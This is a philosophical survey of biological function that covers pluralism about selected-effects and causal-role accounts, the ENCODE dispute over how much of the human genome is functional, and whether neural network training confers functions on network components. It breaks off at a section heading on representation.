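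The proposal gives a causal-role account the standard of malfunction it lacked, since a damaged heart would pump if the body were as it should be. But it doesn't limit which capacities count. A fully functional body also makes a thumping noise, and the heart contributes to that. It also doesn't settle the case of the new enzyme, because it is unclear whether a bacterium with an unselected part can count as fully functional. The rejoinder did not discuss the proposal.

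By the end, both sides accepted that biologists use "function" in more than one way. Hundertmark and colleagues wrote that philosophers should not be the "function police", and Dong and Piccinini agreed that using the word for selected effects is legitimate. Each side still thought its own notion was the fundamental one. In the comments, Hundertmark added that a pluralist must say in which contexts each notion applies, because otherwise nobody can tell which counterexamples matter.

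## Pluralism about biological function

Both sides of the Brains Blog exchange allowed that biologists use "function" in more than one way, as many philosophers of biology had believed since about 1990. The usual form of function pluralism holds that the selected-effects and causal-role accounts are both correct, because each describes what biologists sometimes mean by the word.

### How philosophers came to accept both accounts

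Cummins denied that a part's function explains why the part is there, so accepting his account seemed to mean rejecting Wright's. In 1989 Millikan suggested that the word "function" is ambiguous, and Godfrey-Smith took up her suggestion in a 1993 article subtitled "Consensus Without Unity". The consensus was on Wright's idea, which philosophers had by then restricted to lineages shaped by selection. Unity was missing because, in Godfrey-Smith's view, Cummins had described a second kind of function that was just as real. He wanted philosophers to accept both kinds and "keep them strictly distinct".

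His example is myelin, the sheath around some brain cells. A biologist who says that its function is to let signals travel efficiently over long distances may be explaining why brains contain myelin or how brains manage certain complex tasks. The statement may be true on both readings, but the first explanation requires evidence about what selection favoured, while the second requires only evidence about how brains work now.

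The main argument for pluralism generalises from cases like this. When biologists name a function, they are sometimes explaining why a trait exists, as Caro and his colleagues were with zebra stripes, and sometimes explaining how something works. Garson contrasts Caro's paper with a 2015 study by Kathleen Prudic and her colleagues of the eyespots on butterfly wings, which draw predators' attacks away from vital organs. Prudic and her colleagues emphasised that they only wanted to show how the spots help butterflies survive today. If selected effects are the best account of the first kind of claim and causal roles the best account of the second, biology needs both accounts.

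The argument supports two senses of "function" better than it supports this particular pair of accounts. Prudic's team studied a contribution to survival, and Garson suggests that the causal-role account may need an added requirement that the capacity promote fitness. That requirement would bring it close to the propensity and goal-contribution accounts. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, note that Garson has since come to doubt that causal roles capture biologists' other uses of the word at all.

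Even so, the pairing has attracted many supporters. Besides Millikan and Godfrey-Smith, Garson lists Neander, Griffiths, Amundson and Lauder, Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, Frédéric Bouchard, and Robert Brandon. He also lists Sandra Mitchell, a pluralist who does not accept that these are the two main senses.

Boorse objected in 2002 that pluralism solves only half of the problem with the two accounts. As Cheng reports the objection, a pluralist can handle functions that the selected-effects account leaves out, such as those of new mutations, by assigning them to the causal-role account. But if each account also counts things as functions that are not, accepting both accounts means accepting the mistakes of both. The causal-role account counts making rainbows as a function of mist. The selected-effects account assigns functions to segregation distorters, genes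 that end up in more than their expected share of an animal's sperm or eggs, because selection favours them for this even though it does the animal no good.

Cheng answers that the causal-role notion is a technical one for sciences such as anatomy, so we should expect it to sound odd when applied to the weather. For the distorters, he finds two replies from Godfrey-Smith's work plausible. We can accept that they have functions, or we can require that a function also benefit the organism. These replies are reasonable, but the one about the weather works only if we can tell which notion suits which sciences or questions.

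### Kitcher's attempt to unify them

Kitcher's *Function and Design* (1993) proposed that both kinds of function depend on design, which can come from human intentions or natural selection. Godfrey-Smith, who read the paper before it was published, describes two ways design can be involved. In the direct case, a part is there because selection or a designer favoured what it does. In the indirect case, the whole system is a product of design, and the part helps it meet some demand from its environment, wherever the part came from.

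Kitcher illustrates the indirect case with a machine whose designer failed to notice that two of its parts had to be connected. A screw accidentally falls in and connects them, which allows the machine to run. Kitcher says the screw's function is to make this connection. Rocks that happen to widen a river delta have no function on his view, because the river is not a product of design. His view thus excludes many of the cases that are problems for causal-role theorists, but still lets a useful accident have a function. The "blueprint functions" of Hundertmark and colleagues are similar, since they also use past selection to set a standard for the whole organism without requiring selection for each part.

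Godfrey-Smith thought Kitcher's proposal was about as good as a unified theory could be, but he rejected it. His counterexample comes from the biologist Richard Levins's work on fruit flies. In many invertebrates, heat speeds up development and produces smaller adults. Fruit flies need to be larger in dry places, where a small body loses moisture too quickly. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot areas are humid and the cool areas are dry, so the flies grow large where they need to. Around Puerto Rico, the hot areas are dry, so the same effect of heat makes the flies small where they need to be large.

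Kitcher's account seems to imply that the chemistry of the Middle Eastern flies has the function of adjusting their size to the humidity. Godfrey-Smith thinks this mistakes luck for design. Heat is bound to make fruit flies smaller because of how they are built, and this effect happens to suit one population and harm the other. He accepts that the chemistry has a causal-role function in both populations, because it helps explain how each responds to its surroundings.

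The example of the flies will persuade only people who already think that a lucky benefit is not a function, and Kitcher's example of the screw suggests that he does not think this. Godfrey-Smith anticipated this and gave a more general argument. He argues that explaining why a part exists and explaining what a system can do are separate scientific projects, and he sees no third project that includes both. Something can contribute to a river delta in the same sense that a part of the eye contributes to human vision. The parts of the eye also have a history of selection, but that is a further fact about them. He concludes that even if biologists only ever analyse designed systems, a theory of function should not build this restriction into its definition.

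The drawback of Godfrey-Smith's view is clearest in the case of a tumour. Suppose that selection favoured a stretch of DNA for keeping cell division in check, and that a mutation in it now helps a tumour grow. A cancer researcher can give the mutated DNA a causal-role function in the tumour, although it is malfunctioning by the standard of selection. Kitcher denies that it has any function in the tumour. Godfrey-Smith admits that this denial is appealing, but he accepts both descriptions. He also thinks one can define malfunction without selection, much as Conley does, by comparing a part with others of its type. What counts as a malfunction would then depend on which capacity someone was explaining.

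Godfrey-Smith said there is no strong reason for two such different things to share a name. The pre-Darwinian notion of function was probably tied to design and may have been unified. He doubted that biologists would now change their vocabulary.

### Different fields or different questions

If "function" has two senses, readers need some way to tell which one a biologist means. One answer, which Garson calls "between-discipline pluralism", is that evolutionary biologists generally mean selected effects, whereas anatomists, physiologists, neuroscientists and molecular biologists generally mean causal roles. Griffiths, for example, thinks that biologists in these other fields study causal functions unless they turn to evolutionary questions. If he is right, readers can usually tell which sense is meant from the author's field. Davini (2022), in *Function Pluralism in Biology*, reports that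 most philosophers of biology hold some version of this view.

Garson distinguishes two arguments for pluralism. The sociolinguistic argument is that biochemists and developmental biologists often assign functions in their papers without mentioning selection, which suggests that they are not talking about it. The ontological argument is about the things that have the functions. Maclaurin and Sterelny give the example of the ponyfish, which has an organ that lights up its underside so that predators below don't see a dark shape against the bright water above. Ponyfish with this organ survived better than those without it, so its function can be a selected effect. But ecologists also assign functions to whole groups of organisms within a local community, and local communities do not have daughter communities that resemble them. If groups like these have no history of selection, their functions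 cannot be selected effects.

Neander objects to the division of fields, which she calls "popular pluralism". She argues that physiologists have to generalise by describing a body whose parts all function normally, because bodies vary too much to analyse each one. She thinks selected effects are the best account of normal function, so she concludes that physiologists rely on them even if they never mention evolution. Neander acknowledges that a selected function has no causal effect on the workings of the body that physiologists use it to describe.

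Her conclusion depends on selection being the best source of the standard for normal function. Boorse would take the standard from what most hearts do, and Mossio and colleagues would take it from what the body needs to maintain itself. If either is right, physiologists need a notion of normal function, but they don't need a history of selection to define it.

Garson draws a more cautious lesson, that people can be committed to things they don't mention. A scientist who says that one event caused another rarely adds that the second would not have happened without the first, but on some theories of causation the claim partly means that. The evidence a biologist collects doesn't settle which sense of "function" is meant either, since someone who believes that functions are selected effects might still think that the easiest way to find them is to watch what animals do now. Garson proposes to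 identify the sense by the purpose of the claim. By this rule, biologists are committed to selected effects when they use "function" to explain why something exists and to allow that it could fail. Otherwise, they are committed to causal roles. He expects many cases to be ambiguous, and he admits that his rule assumes a controversial view about which theory best explains those two features.

Garson's main objection is that between-discipline pluralists think of selection only as evolution by natural selection. On his generalized account, selection also happens within a single lifetime, so neuroscientists can encounter selected effects without asking about evolution. His example is an experiment from the 1960s in which Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel deprived kittens of sight in one eye from birth. Most neurons in a normal cat's visual cortex respond to both eyes, but within weeks most of these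 kittens' neurons responded only to the other eye. Lack of use doesn't explain this by itself, because kittens raised in complete darkness keep the usual mixture of connections. The active connections must somehow have eliminated the inactive ones. Garson says that the surviving connections have the function of carrying visual information, because they survived by doing so.

He therefore recommends "within-discipline pluralism", on which biologists in any field may ask why something is there or how it works, and may mean something different by "function" with each question. He claims that one advantage of this view is that it encourages people to look for selection where they wouldn't otherwise expect it. The kitten example shows that neuroscientists can ask both questions about the same connection, but not that they often mean selected function when they use the word.

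### The criticism from ecology

Dussault and Bouchard argue that ecology, at least, fits between-discipline pluralism quite well. Ecosystems don't reproduce, but some last longer than others, and Garson counts lasting longer as a way of being selected. His account might therefore seem to cover the roles ecologists assign to species, such as pollinating plants or fixing nitrogen.

Dussault and Bouchard give two reasons for thinking that it does not. First, Garson requires the things under selection to form a population whose members affect one another's use of shared resources, but ecosystems have vague boundaries, and a new one may replace an old one species by species without the two ever competing. Second, and more importantly, ecologists who describe a species' role usually want to explain how an ecosystem keeps its processes going, not why the species lives there.

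They illustrate this with the forests of Samoa, where many trees depend on fruit-eating bats and birds to spread their seeds. When cyclones struck in the early 1990s, the population of one bat species fell by 90 per cent and another's by less than 10 per cent. Seeds continued to spread because species that had previously spread few of them took over. An ecologist who wants to know how well a forest will withstand a storm needs to count these reserve species as functional before the storm. On Garson's account, a species that had always been in reserve would get its function only once its contribution had helped to keep it in the forest. Lightning is an even clearer case, since it does about 5 to 8 per cent of nitrogen fixation but nobody thinks it occurs because ecosystems need nitrogen.

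Dussault and Bouchard prefer a version of Bigelow and Pargetter's propensity account, on which a species has a function if its presence makes the ecosystem more likely to persist. They note that their point about pluralism would still hold if the causal-role account suited ecology better. Garson can accept most of this, since he never claimed that every function is a selected effect. But he did deny that the senses of "function" divide neatly by field, and ecologists seem to use mainly one sense. Dussault and Bouchard add that if many fields were like ecology, the selected-effects account would be true of only a small part of biology.

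This criticism doesn't undermine Garson's claim that two biologists in the same field can mean different things by "function", but it does show that finding selection processes in a field doesn't establish what its members usually mean by the word. Garson argues mostly from chosen examples, and Dussault and Bouchard from what ecologists are trying to explain. A systematic survey of papers would test how strongly the sense of "function" correlates with the field better than either argument does.

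### Several senses in one explanation

Cusimano and Sterner, in *Integrative Pluralism for Biological Function*, criticise both forms of pluralism for assuming that each sense of "function" belongs to its own set of questions. Their main evidence comes from research on how proteins acquire new functions. In one model, a gene codes for a protein that selection has favoured for two jobs. Because of the protein's chemistry, any mutation that improves it for one job makes it worse at the other. A copying error then gives some individuals two copies of the gene. Mutations can now adapt each copy to a different one of the two jobs, and selection spreads the pair through the population.

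To explain why the duplicated gene spread, biologists who use this model have to mention the jobs for which selection favoured the original gene, the roles that particular amino acids play in the protein, and the advantage that the second copy gives its owner. Cusimano and Sterner count these as the selected, causal-role and propensity senses of "function". They call their view "integrative pluralism", and they think biologists have a better reason to keep one word than Godfrey-Smith allowed, because one explanation uses all three senses together.

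They are right that dividing questions neatly among the senses is too simple. But the example depends on the senses remaining distinct. As they point out, the selected function belongs to the copies of the gene, the causal roles belong to amino acids, and the propensity belongs to having the duplication. Each sense answers a smaller question within the larger one, and confusing them would make the explanation wrong.

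Cusimano and Sterner also reject a different way of unifying the accounts, proposed by Denis Walsh and André Ariew, who treat every function as a causal contribution to some activity of a system. On this view, evolutionary functions are a special case in which the contribution is to past or present fitness. Cusimano and Sterner reply that selection can favour a property of a whole animal, such as its body mass, without anyone needing to analyse the animal into parts. If so, not every selected effect began as a causal role.

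### How the accounts compare

The table applies the five main accounts to the same four cases. The vestigial organ is the emu's wing, considered as a means of flying, and the new mutation produces an enzyme that digests a new food.

| Account | Heart pumping | Heart sound | Emu's wing, for flying | New enzyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected-effects | Function | No function | No function, if only recent selection counts | No function until selection has favoured it |
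| Causal-role | Function, relative to circulation | Function, relative to diagnosis by stethoscope | No function, since the wing cannot produce flight | Function from the first use |
| Propensity | Function | Function on the original definition; none if the effect must also help preserve the trait | No function | Function from the start |
| Organizational | Primary function | Secondary function where there are doctors | No function | Function once it helps maintain the organism |
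| Goal-contribution | Function | Depends on whether the trait is the heart or the sound | No function | Function, though critics ask how a first instance can be a regular contribution |

All five agree about pumping and, if only recent selection counts, about the emu's wing. They disagree about the heart sound and the new enzyme, which are useful but were not favoured by selection. Kitcher's design account would probably give the enzyme a function, since the enzyme resembles the lucky screw.

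### When pluralism does no harm

Biologists could easily talk past one another because "function" has two senses, but they seldom seem to. The arguments above suggest four conditions under which having two senses is harmless, though the list itself does not appear in any of the works discussed here.

1. Why a thing exists and how it works are distinct questions.
2. The context shows which sense of "function" a writer means.
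3. Nobody infers one kind of function from the other without evidence.
4. The two accounts usually give the same verdict, because selection acts through what traits presently do.

The research on gene duplication shows that questions can meet the requirement of being distinct even when they belong to one investigation, as long as answering one does not count as answering the other. Cusimano and Sterner give the example of the gene for lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk. One can ask why the gene persisted in humans before farming, or what the enzyme does for an adult who drinks milk. Someone could answer either question correctly without knowing the answer to the other.

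Context often shows which sense of "function" a writer means. Caro's team wrote about what had driven the evolution of stripes, while Prudic's team said it was not trying to explain how a trait had evolved. The sentence about myelin doesn't make the sense clear on its own, and the author's field is only a rough guide. Confusion is most likely when researchers announce a result to people outside their field, as happened in the dispute over how much of the human genome is functional.

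The condition about evidence allows biologists to infer one kind of function from the other, as they routinely do in both directions. They can detect past selection by comparing the sequences of related proteins, without knowing what the individual amino acids do. They also use rates of change in protein families with a shared history of selection to predict what amino acids do in unrelated genes. In each case something besides the word "function" supports the inference. Without such support, one could argue that selection must have favoured hearts for making sounds because heart sounds help doctors.

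Godfrey-Smith says only that the two perspectives sometimes lead to the same function. The reason for the stronger claim that they usually do is that selection can favour a trait only through what it does for particular organisms in their lifetimes. While their way of life stays much the same, whatever recently kept the trait in existence is likely to be something it still does. Inferring what selection favoured from what a trait does now is less reliable, because a trait does many things that selection never favoured. The two perspectives also lead to different functions when circumstances change quickly, as they do for a new mutation or a species in a new habitat. When both lead to the same function, a biologist who mistakes one sense of function for the other will usually still name the right one. Otherwise, the mistake leads to a false conclusion, and only context and independent evidence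 can prevent it.

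## The dispute over how much of the human genome is functional

In September 2012, *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) assigned "biochemical functions" to 80 per cent of the genome, and the two senses of "function" became a problem for working scientists. The paper came from the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, or ENCODE, a project that set out in 2003 to find every functional element in the human genome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The ENCODE Project and the ENCODE Controversy*, 442 researchers worked on the project's main phase, which ended with 30 papers.

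The figure surprised many biologists, because only about 1.2 per cent of the genome codes for proteins. Susumu Ohno promoted the term "junk DNA" in 1972, and many later biologists used it loosely for DNA that neither codes for proteins nor helps regulate the DNA that does. When the figure appeared, a news article in *Science* announced the "eulogy for junk DNA", as Doolittle and Brunet (2017) recall in *On causal roles and selected effects*.

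### What the consortium measured

The consortium counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it encodes a product, such as a protein, or shows "a reproducible biochemical signature". It looked for these signatures in 147 cell types. Some tests found DNA that cells copy into RNA. Others used antibodies to pull out the stretches that particular proteins bind. Regulatory DNA has to be exposed for the cell's machinery to reach it, and the enzyme DNase I cuts exposed DNA more readily. Easily cut stretches therefore became candidates for regulating genes. Further tests mapped chemical marks on histones, the proteins that DNA winds around.

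| What the consortium counted | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any element at all | 80.4% |
| DNA that cells copy into RNA | 62% |
| DNA with many histone marks | 56.1% |
| Everything except RNA and broad histone marks | 44.2% |
| Exposed DNA | 15.2% |
| Regions that the tested proteins bind | 8.1% |
| Short binding sequences and "footprints", where a bound protein shields the DNA from the enzyme | 8.5% |

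A position in the genome counts towards the 80.4 per cent if any test gave a signal there in any type of cell. Adding tests or cell types can raise the total but can't lower it, and the consortium thought its figures were too low because it hadn't examined every type of cell. Much of the RNA comes from introns, stretches inside genes that cells copy and then cut out. The consortium's most conservative measure, in the last row of the table, is 8.5 per cent, and the same data could have supported that as the headline figure.

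### Estimates from conservation

Purifying selection is natural selection that removes harmful mutations. DNA under purifying selection changes more slowly than DNA whose sequence makes no difference to the organism. To find it, researchers line up the genomes of related species and compare how fast each stretch has changed with how fast presumably neutral DNA has changed. For the neutral DNA, they often use the remains of old transposable elements, sequences that spread by copying themselves around the genome.

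Kellis, Wold and colleagues (2014), members of the ENCODE consortium, review the evidence in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*. Comparisons among mammals gave an estimate that 5 per cent of the genome is under selection. Methods that use other neutral sequences, or allow for DNA that selection preserves only in some lineages, each gave roughly 12 to 15 per cent. Studies of variation among living people suggest that a further 4 to 11 per cent, outside the protein-coding genes, may be under selection in particular lineages. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020) gives a range of 3 to 15 per cent from evolutionary studies.

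These methods can miss functional DNA. Comparisons between species cannot detect sequences that matter only in humans, and they have trouble with immunity genes, which change quickly even among close relatives. Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, add that the method is circular because it assumes that the old transposable elements have no function. If some of them do, they have changed more slowly than neutral DNA, which makes other sequences look less conserved than they are. This is a fair objection to treating 5 per cent as a ceiling, but the methods that use other neutral sequences have raised the estimate only to about 15 per cent, still far below 80 per cent.

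The consortium itself looked for selection that comparisons across mammals would miss. It examined about 104 million positions in DNA that only primates have, leaving out repetitive sequences, and found that 65 per cent lay in ENCODE elements. New variants at these positions tended to be rarer in human populations than variants elsewhere, as expected if selection were removing some of them. This is good evidence that some of the elements matter to survival or reproduction, but an average over so many positions doesn't show how many do.

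Combining evidence from conservation and biochemical signals gives another estimate. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* (2015) treats both as consequences of an underlying function and uses 22 such measures to calculate the probability that each position is functional. That probability is above one half for 33.3 per cent of the genome, though a different cut-off would have given a different percentage.

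### Why activity does not show selection

Graur, Zheng and colleagues (2013), in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, argued that purifying selection preserves less than 10 per cent of the genome, so if 80 per cent were functional, as the ENCODE consortium claimed, at least 70 per cent would have functions that no mutation could harm. They thought this absurd and blamed the consortium for using a causal-role notion of function when biologists normally mean selected effects. In their view, a biologist who deletes a gene to see what happens studies its causal role only as a clue to what selection favoured it for.

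The biochemist W. Ford Doolittle made a different argument, based on genome size. Ohno had noted that the genomes of lungfish and salamanders can be 36 times as large as ours. The Japanese pufferfish has about an eighth as much DNA as a human but roughly as many protein-coding genes. In *Is junk DNA bunk?*, Doolittle (2013) asks how many functional elements ENCODE's tests would find in a much larger genome. If they found about as many as in ours, it would be sensible to call the rest of the larger genome junk, or at least to assign it some structural role.

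Suppose that the tests used to identify functional elements in human DNA found 36 times as many in a lungfish. One could conclude that a lungfish is far more complicated than a person, that it needs much more DNA to do the same work, or that the tests detect a lot of activity that makes no difference to the animal. Few people would accept the first conclusion, and the third would also apply to human DNA. Mattick and Dinger point out that some large genomes result from polyploidy (having extra sets of chromosomes). But polyploidy explains only how the extra DNA got there, not why the organism would need it.

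Doolittle and Brunet also point out a simple mistake in inferring function from activity. Genes that matter to an organism are active in certain ways, but not everything active in those ways must matter. Some activity in cells is random, and proteins bind to any sequence that happens to suit them. The bacterial enzyme EcoRI, for example, cuts DNA at the sequence GAATTC. If the four letters of DNA occurred at random and equally often, this sequence would appear once in every 4,096 positions, or about 700,000 times in a genome of 3 billion letters. Nobody thinks that human DNA contains these sites so that a bacterial enzyme can cut it. Many of the proteins that regulate human genes also recognise short sequences, 6 to 15 letters long.

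Kellis and colleagues supply some of the best evidence for this criticism. In developing red blood cells, a protein called GATA1 has to bind certain stretches of DNA for them to regulate genes properly, but it also binds many others that show no sign of regulating anything. Of the DNA that cells copy into one major class of RNA, 70 per cent yields less than about one molecule per cell. Some rare RNA may still be important. But preventing every stray copy would require machinery that uses a lot of a cell's resources, so one should expect some even in a healthy cell.

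The selected-effects account alone doesn't imply a figure near 10 per cent, however. Doolittle and Brunet attribute about half of the human genome to transposable elements, which spread because they were good at copying themselves. Doolittle and Brunet write that these elements have functions, "but for themselves, not for us". Selection favoured the elements whether or not they helped the animal, as it did the segregation distorters that Boorse used against pluralism. The percentage of DNA that is functional therefore depends on whether one counts selection among pieces of DNA or only among organisms. Graur and Doolittle must count only selection among organisms to call this DNA junk.

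### Whether the reply answers the criticism

Kellis and colleagues answered in 2014 that there is "no universal definition of what constitutes function". They described three ways of looking for it. Geneticists change a sequence and see whether the organism or cell changes, evolutionary biologists look for conservation, and biochemists measure activity. Each method misses some functional DNA. For example, researchers have deleted long, highly conserved stretches of DNA from mice without visible effect, perhaps because other stretches do the same job. Kellis and colleagues conceded that biochemical signatures alone cannot prove function, and called the project's maps "far more important than any interim estimate" of the functional share.

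Two of their examples come from the genes for haemoglobin. One stretch of DNA near these genes increases gene activity in red blood cells, yet it is hardly conserved across mammals. Another helps to turn off the fetal form of haemoglobin in adults. It is also almost unconserved across mammals, partly because only primates turn the fetal genes off at this stage. A conservation test across mammals would miss both. But biochemical activity alone would not have shown that they do anything. That evidence came from experiments on how they affect genes.

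Their article presents the three methods as different kinds of evidence, without separating selected effects from causal roles. This matters because correcting errors should bring two kinds of evidence for the same thing into agreement, but measurements of two different things can disagree and both be right. After critics complained about the omission, the ENCODE scientists agreed in *Reply to Brunet and Doolittle* (2014) that the distinction is useful. They added that their catalogue contains both kinds of element, and that variation in either can affect human traits and disease. Garson takes this to mean that working scientists explicitly endorse function pluralism.

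The endorsement answers the charge that the consortium had no coherent notion of function. It is also a good reason to keep studying DNA that selection ignores. For example, selection never favoured the Huntington's disease repeats for causing the disease, but a doctor wants to know what they do. Doolittle and Brunet use the same repeats to show that a causal role need not be a selected effect. Germain, Ratti and Boem (2014) defend ENCODE along these lines, arguing that it was part of biomedical discovery, where the important question is whether the presence or absence of a sequence could affect something relevant to medicine.

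But the consortium had not shown that the 80 per cent has a "causal-role function". Cummins's definition requires a contribution to some capacity of a larger system. Being easy for DNase I to cut contributes to nothing the cell does, since the experimenter added the enzyme. A stray RNA molecule that the cell makes and then destroys contributes nothing to regulating genes or making proteins. If the capacity to be explained were "making RNA", every copied stretch would contribute, but this would resemble analysing a large noise into smaller noises, which Cummins thought had little point. Germain and colleagues say only that the active DNA is "very likely" to have a causal role in phenomena relevant to medicine. For most of it, researchers still have to find that role. Some ENCODE researchers looked for such roles by mutating particular sites and checking whether gene expression changed.

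So the reply is partly a retreat from the original claim and partly a new name for it. The 80.4 per cent figure measures biochemical activity. It is not yet an estimate of causal-role function, and it is even further from an estimate of selected-effect function. It could not refute the idea of junk DNA, because proponents of that idea had always accepted that useless DNA might be active. Under pluralism, a biologist can say that a stretch of DNA has a causal role and no selected effect, but can't establish one by measuring the other. The usual safeguards failed here because the headlines didn't show which sense the consortium meant, and the two senses gave very different totals.

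### Attempts to fix the vocabulary

Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing between "Function" and "Effect" in Genome Biology*, suggest reserving the word "function" for selected effects, so that all structures in the genome have effects but only some have functions. This usage would have prevented the headlines. But anatomists and physiologists who use the word without investigating selection would also have to give it up, and a dispute in genomics gives them little reason to do so.

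*An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* (2015) keeps the selected-effects account of function but classifies DNA more finely. The order of the letters matters in "literal" DNA, while "indifferent" DNA is useful only for its amount. The amount of DNA in a cell correlates with the size of the cell and its nucleus, so selection might favour extra DNA whatever its sequence. Comparing sequences would not detect such selection. Doolittle and Brunet allow for this in their own estimate, writing that perhaps 90 per cent of human DNA doesn't contribute to fitness in a way that depends on its sequence, "and possibly in no way at all".

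They also propose three questions to ask about any stretch of DNA. Does it have any detectable effect beyond its presence? Does that effect now help the organism survive or reproduce? Did past selection for that effect put the DNA there or shape its sequence? They say ENCODE addressed only the first question. These questions are more useful than banning a word, because a researcher can answer one and leave the others open.

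Selection can preserve a gene for an effect that played no part in its spread. Suppose that a gene's product happens to neutralise a poison that no other gene yet makes. A second gene then changes and starts to make the poison. Losing the first gene would now be harmful, so selection preserves it. Doolittle and Brunet would answer no to their question about past selection, because the gene did not spread by neutralising the poison. Godfrey-Smith's version of the selected-effects account, which defines function by the effects that have recently maintained a trait, would eventually count neutralising the poison as the gene's function. Even biologists who agree to define function by selected effects therefore have to say whether they mean the selection that spread a sequence or the selection that now keeps it. Doolittle returned to the meanings of "function" with Stefan Linquist and Alexander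 Palazzo in *Getting clear about the F-word in genomics* (2020).

ENCODE has meanwhile narrowed its definition of a functional element. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020) requires an element that doesn't specify a product to specify biochemical activities "with mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation". This is much closer to a causal-role function in Cummins's sense, since a protein that binds DNA by chance has no such role. The tests still detect activity first, so the definition helps only if researchers then check whether the activity has such a role.

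The dispute continues. Lamm and Veigl, in *A third way to the selected effect/causal role distinction*, think it has relied on too sharp a division between evolutionary and non-evolutionary function. *Genomic indicators of gene function* treats junk as the null hypothesis, so researchers must demonstrate function rather than assume it, and recommends combining evolutionary with biochemical evidence. This rule is sensible for estimating how much of the genome selection maintains. A medical researcher looking for the cause of a disease may prefer to start with every active stretch of DNA near the relevant gene, because testing a useless stretch wastes a few weeks, while ignoring the one that matters could mean never finding the cause.

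## Whether training gives network components functions

If functions depend on history, trained neural networks should be among the easiest cases for identifying them, provided that training is the right kind of history. A network's history is short, and its developers can record every example it received and every change they made to it, whereas a biologist studying the function of a stretch of DNA has to reconstruct its past from indirect evidence.

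### How training works

A neural network is a large calculation made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes the result to the next layer. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank's credit-scoring network with ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. Its programmers train it by giving it old case histories, comparing its outputs with the scores that human assessors gave, and changing the weights to reduce the difference. Before this training, the network isn't a credit-scoring program, and with other examples it could have learned to predict people's favourite films.

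The loss is a number that measures how far a network's outputs are from the correct ones, and gradient descent is the usual method of reducing it. Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*. For an input of 2 the correct output is 6, but *w* starts at 1, so the output is 2. The error is 4, and if the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 16. The slope of the loss at this point is −16, so raising *w* slightly lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves *w* in the direction opposite to the slope, by a small fraction of the slope's size. With a fraction of 0.05, *w* rises to 1.8, the output becomes 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. The steps shrink as *w* approaches 3, where the slope is zero. A real network has a separate slope for each weight, and gradient descent changes all the weights at once.

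In supervised learning, the feedback specifies the correct output for each input. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the example of AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. AlexNet assigns a probability to each category, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the correct one. Its output for one image does not affect which image comes next.

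In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward, which measures how well things are going without specifying what the system should have done. The system's outputs also affect its later inputs. DQN, a system from 2015, learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, with the game score as its reward. It estimates *Q(s, a)*, the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action it moves the estimate part of the way towards a better one, in proportion to this error:

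*R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)*

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *γ* is a discount on later rewards, and *Q(s′, a′)* is the estimate for the best action in the next state. Suppose opening a door scores nothing but leads to a room where picking up a key scores 10 and ends the game. All estimates start at zero, *γ* is 0.9, and each adjustment corrects half the error. After the first game, the estimate for picking up the key is 5. In the second game, the error for opening the door is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The system learns to open the door even though opening it scores nothing itself.

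Large language models usually go through both kinds of training. In pretraining, a model predicts the next word or part of a word in a large body of text. This closely resembles supervised learning, since the text supplies the correct answer. Developers then fine-tune the model, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward.

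A function might be attributed to a single unit, to an attention head, which carries information from earlier words to later ones, or to a direction in the activations. Activations are the numbers that units produce for a particular input, so they change with the input while the weights stay the same. A direction is a pattern across many units that can be present to a greater or lesser degree.

### Butlin's five elements

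Butlin thinks natural selection and learning can both produce functions, since both make things persist because of their effects. He identifies five elements that the two processes share. The table applies these elements to AlexNet and to zebra stripes, on the hypothesis that the stripes deter flies.

| Element | Zebra stripes | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| An entity whose features persist or change | The zebra population, with its various coats | The network, with its weights |
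| An environment | The habitat and its flies | The labelled images and the scoring procedure |
| Inputs from the environment | The conditions that each generation faces | An image |
| Outputs that affect the environment | What the coats do, such as deterring flies | Probabilities for the categories |
| Feedback that determines which features persist | How many offspring the zebras leave | A comparison with the correct label |

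On Butlin's account, a feature's function is the effect that caused it to become stable. After some training, an activation pattern in AlexNet may correlate with pictures of pandas and make the output "panda" more probable. Training preserves the weights responsible because they get pandas labelled correctly, so labelling pandas correctly is their function. They still have this function when a blurred picture makes them fail. This does not give AlexNet a goal, since Butlin attributes goals to whole systems and sets further conditions for having them.

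The five elements alone don't exclude Boorse's leaking hose. The leak is a feature of the hose, gas flows in and out, and the scientist's collapse determines that the leak persists. Butlin mentions this case but follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea rather than looking for a formula that excludes it. Shea's 2018 account is disjunctive. It lists several kinds of process that can confer functions, including natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributions to an organism's own persistence. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that bring about outcomes robustly. Butlin adds that learning processes themselves have functions, which they get from natural selection or from designers.

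These are good reasons to treat training differently from a leak, but Butlin's addition makes the designers relevant. Millikan's theory suggests another way they could matter. If the training procedure has the function of producing a good image classifier, the weights it produces could have derived functions, like the pattern on the chameleon's skin, whether or not training resembles selection. Cappelen and Dever consider three possible sources of purpose in an AI system, without choosing between them: its designers' intentions, whatever corresponds to its own survival, and the needs of the people and the system together.

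### From training to representation

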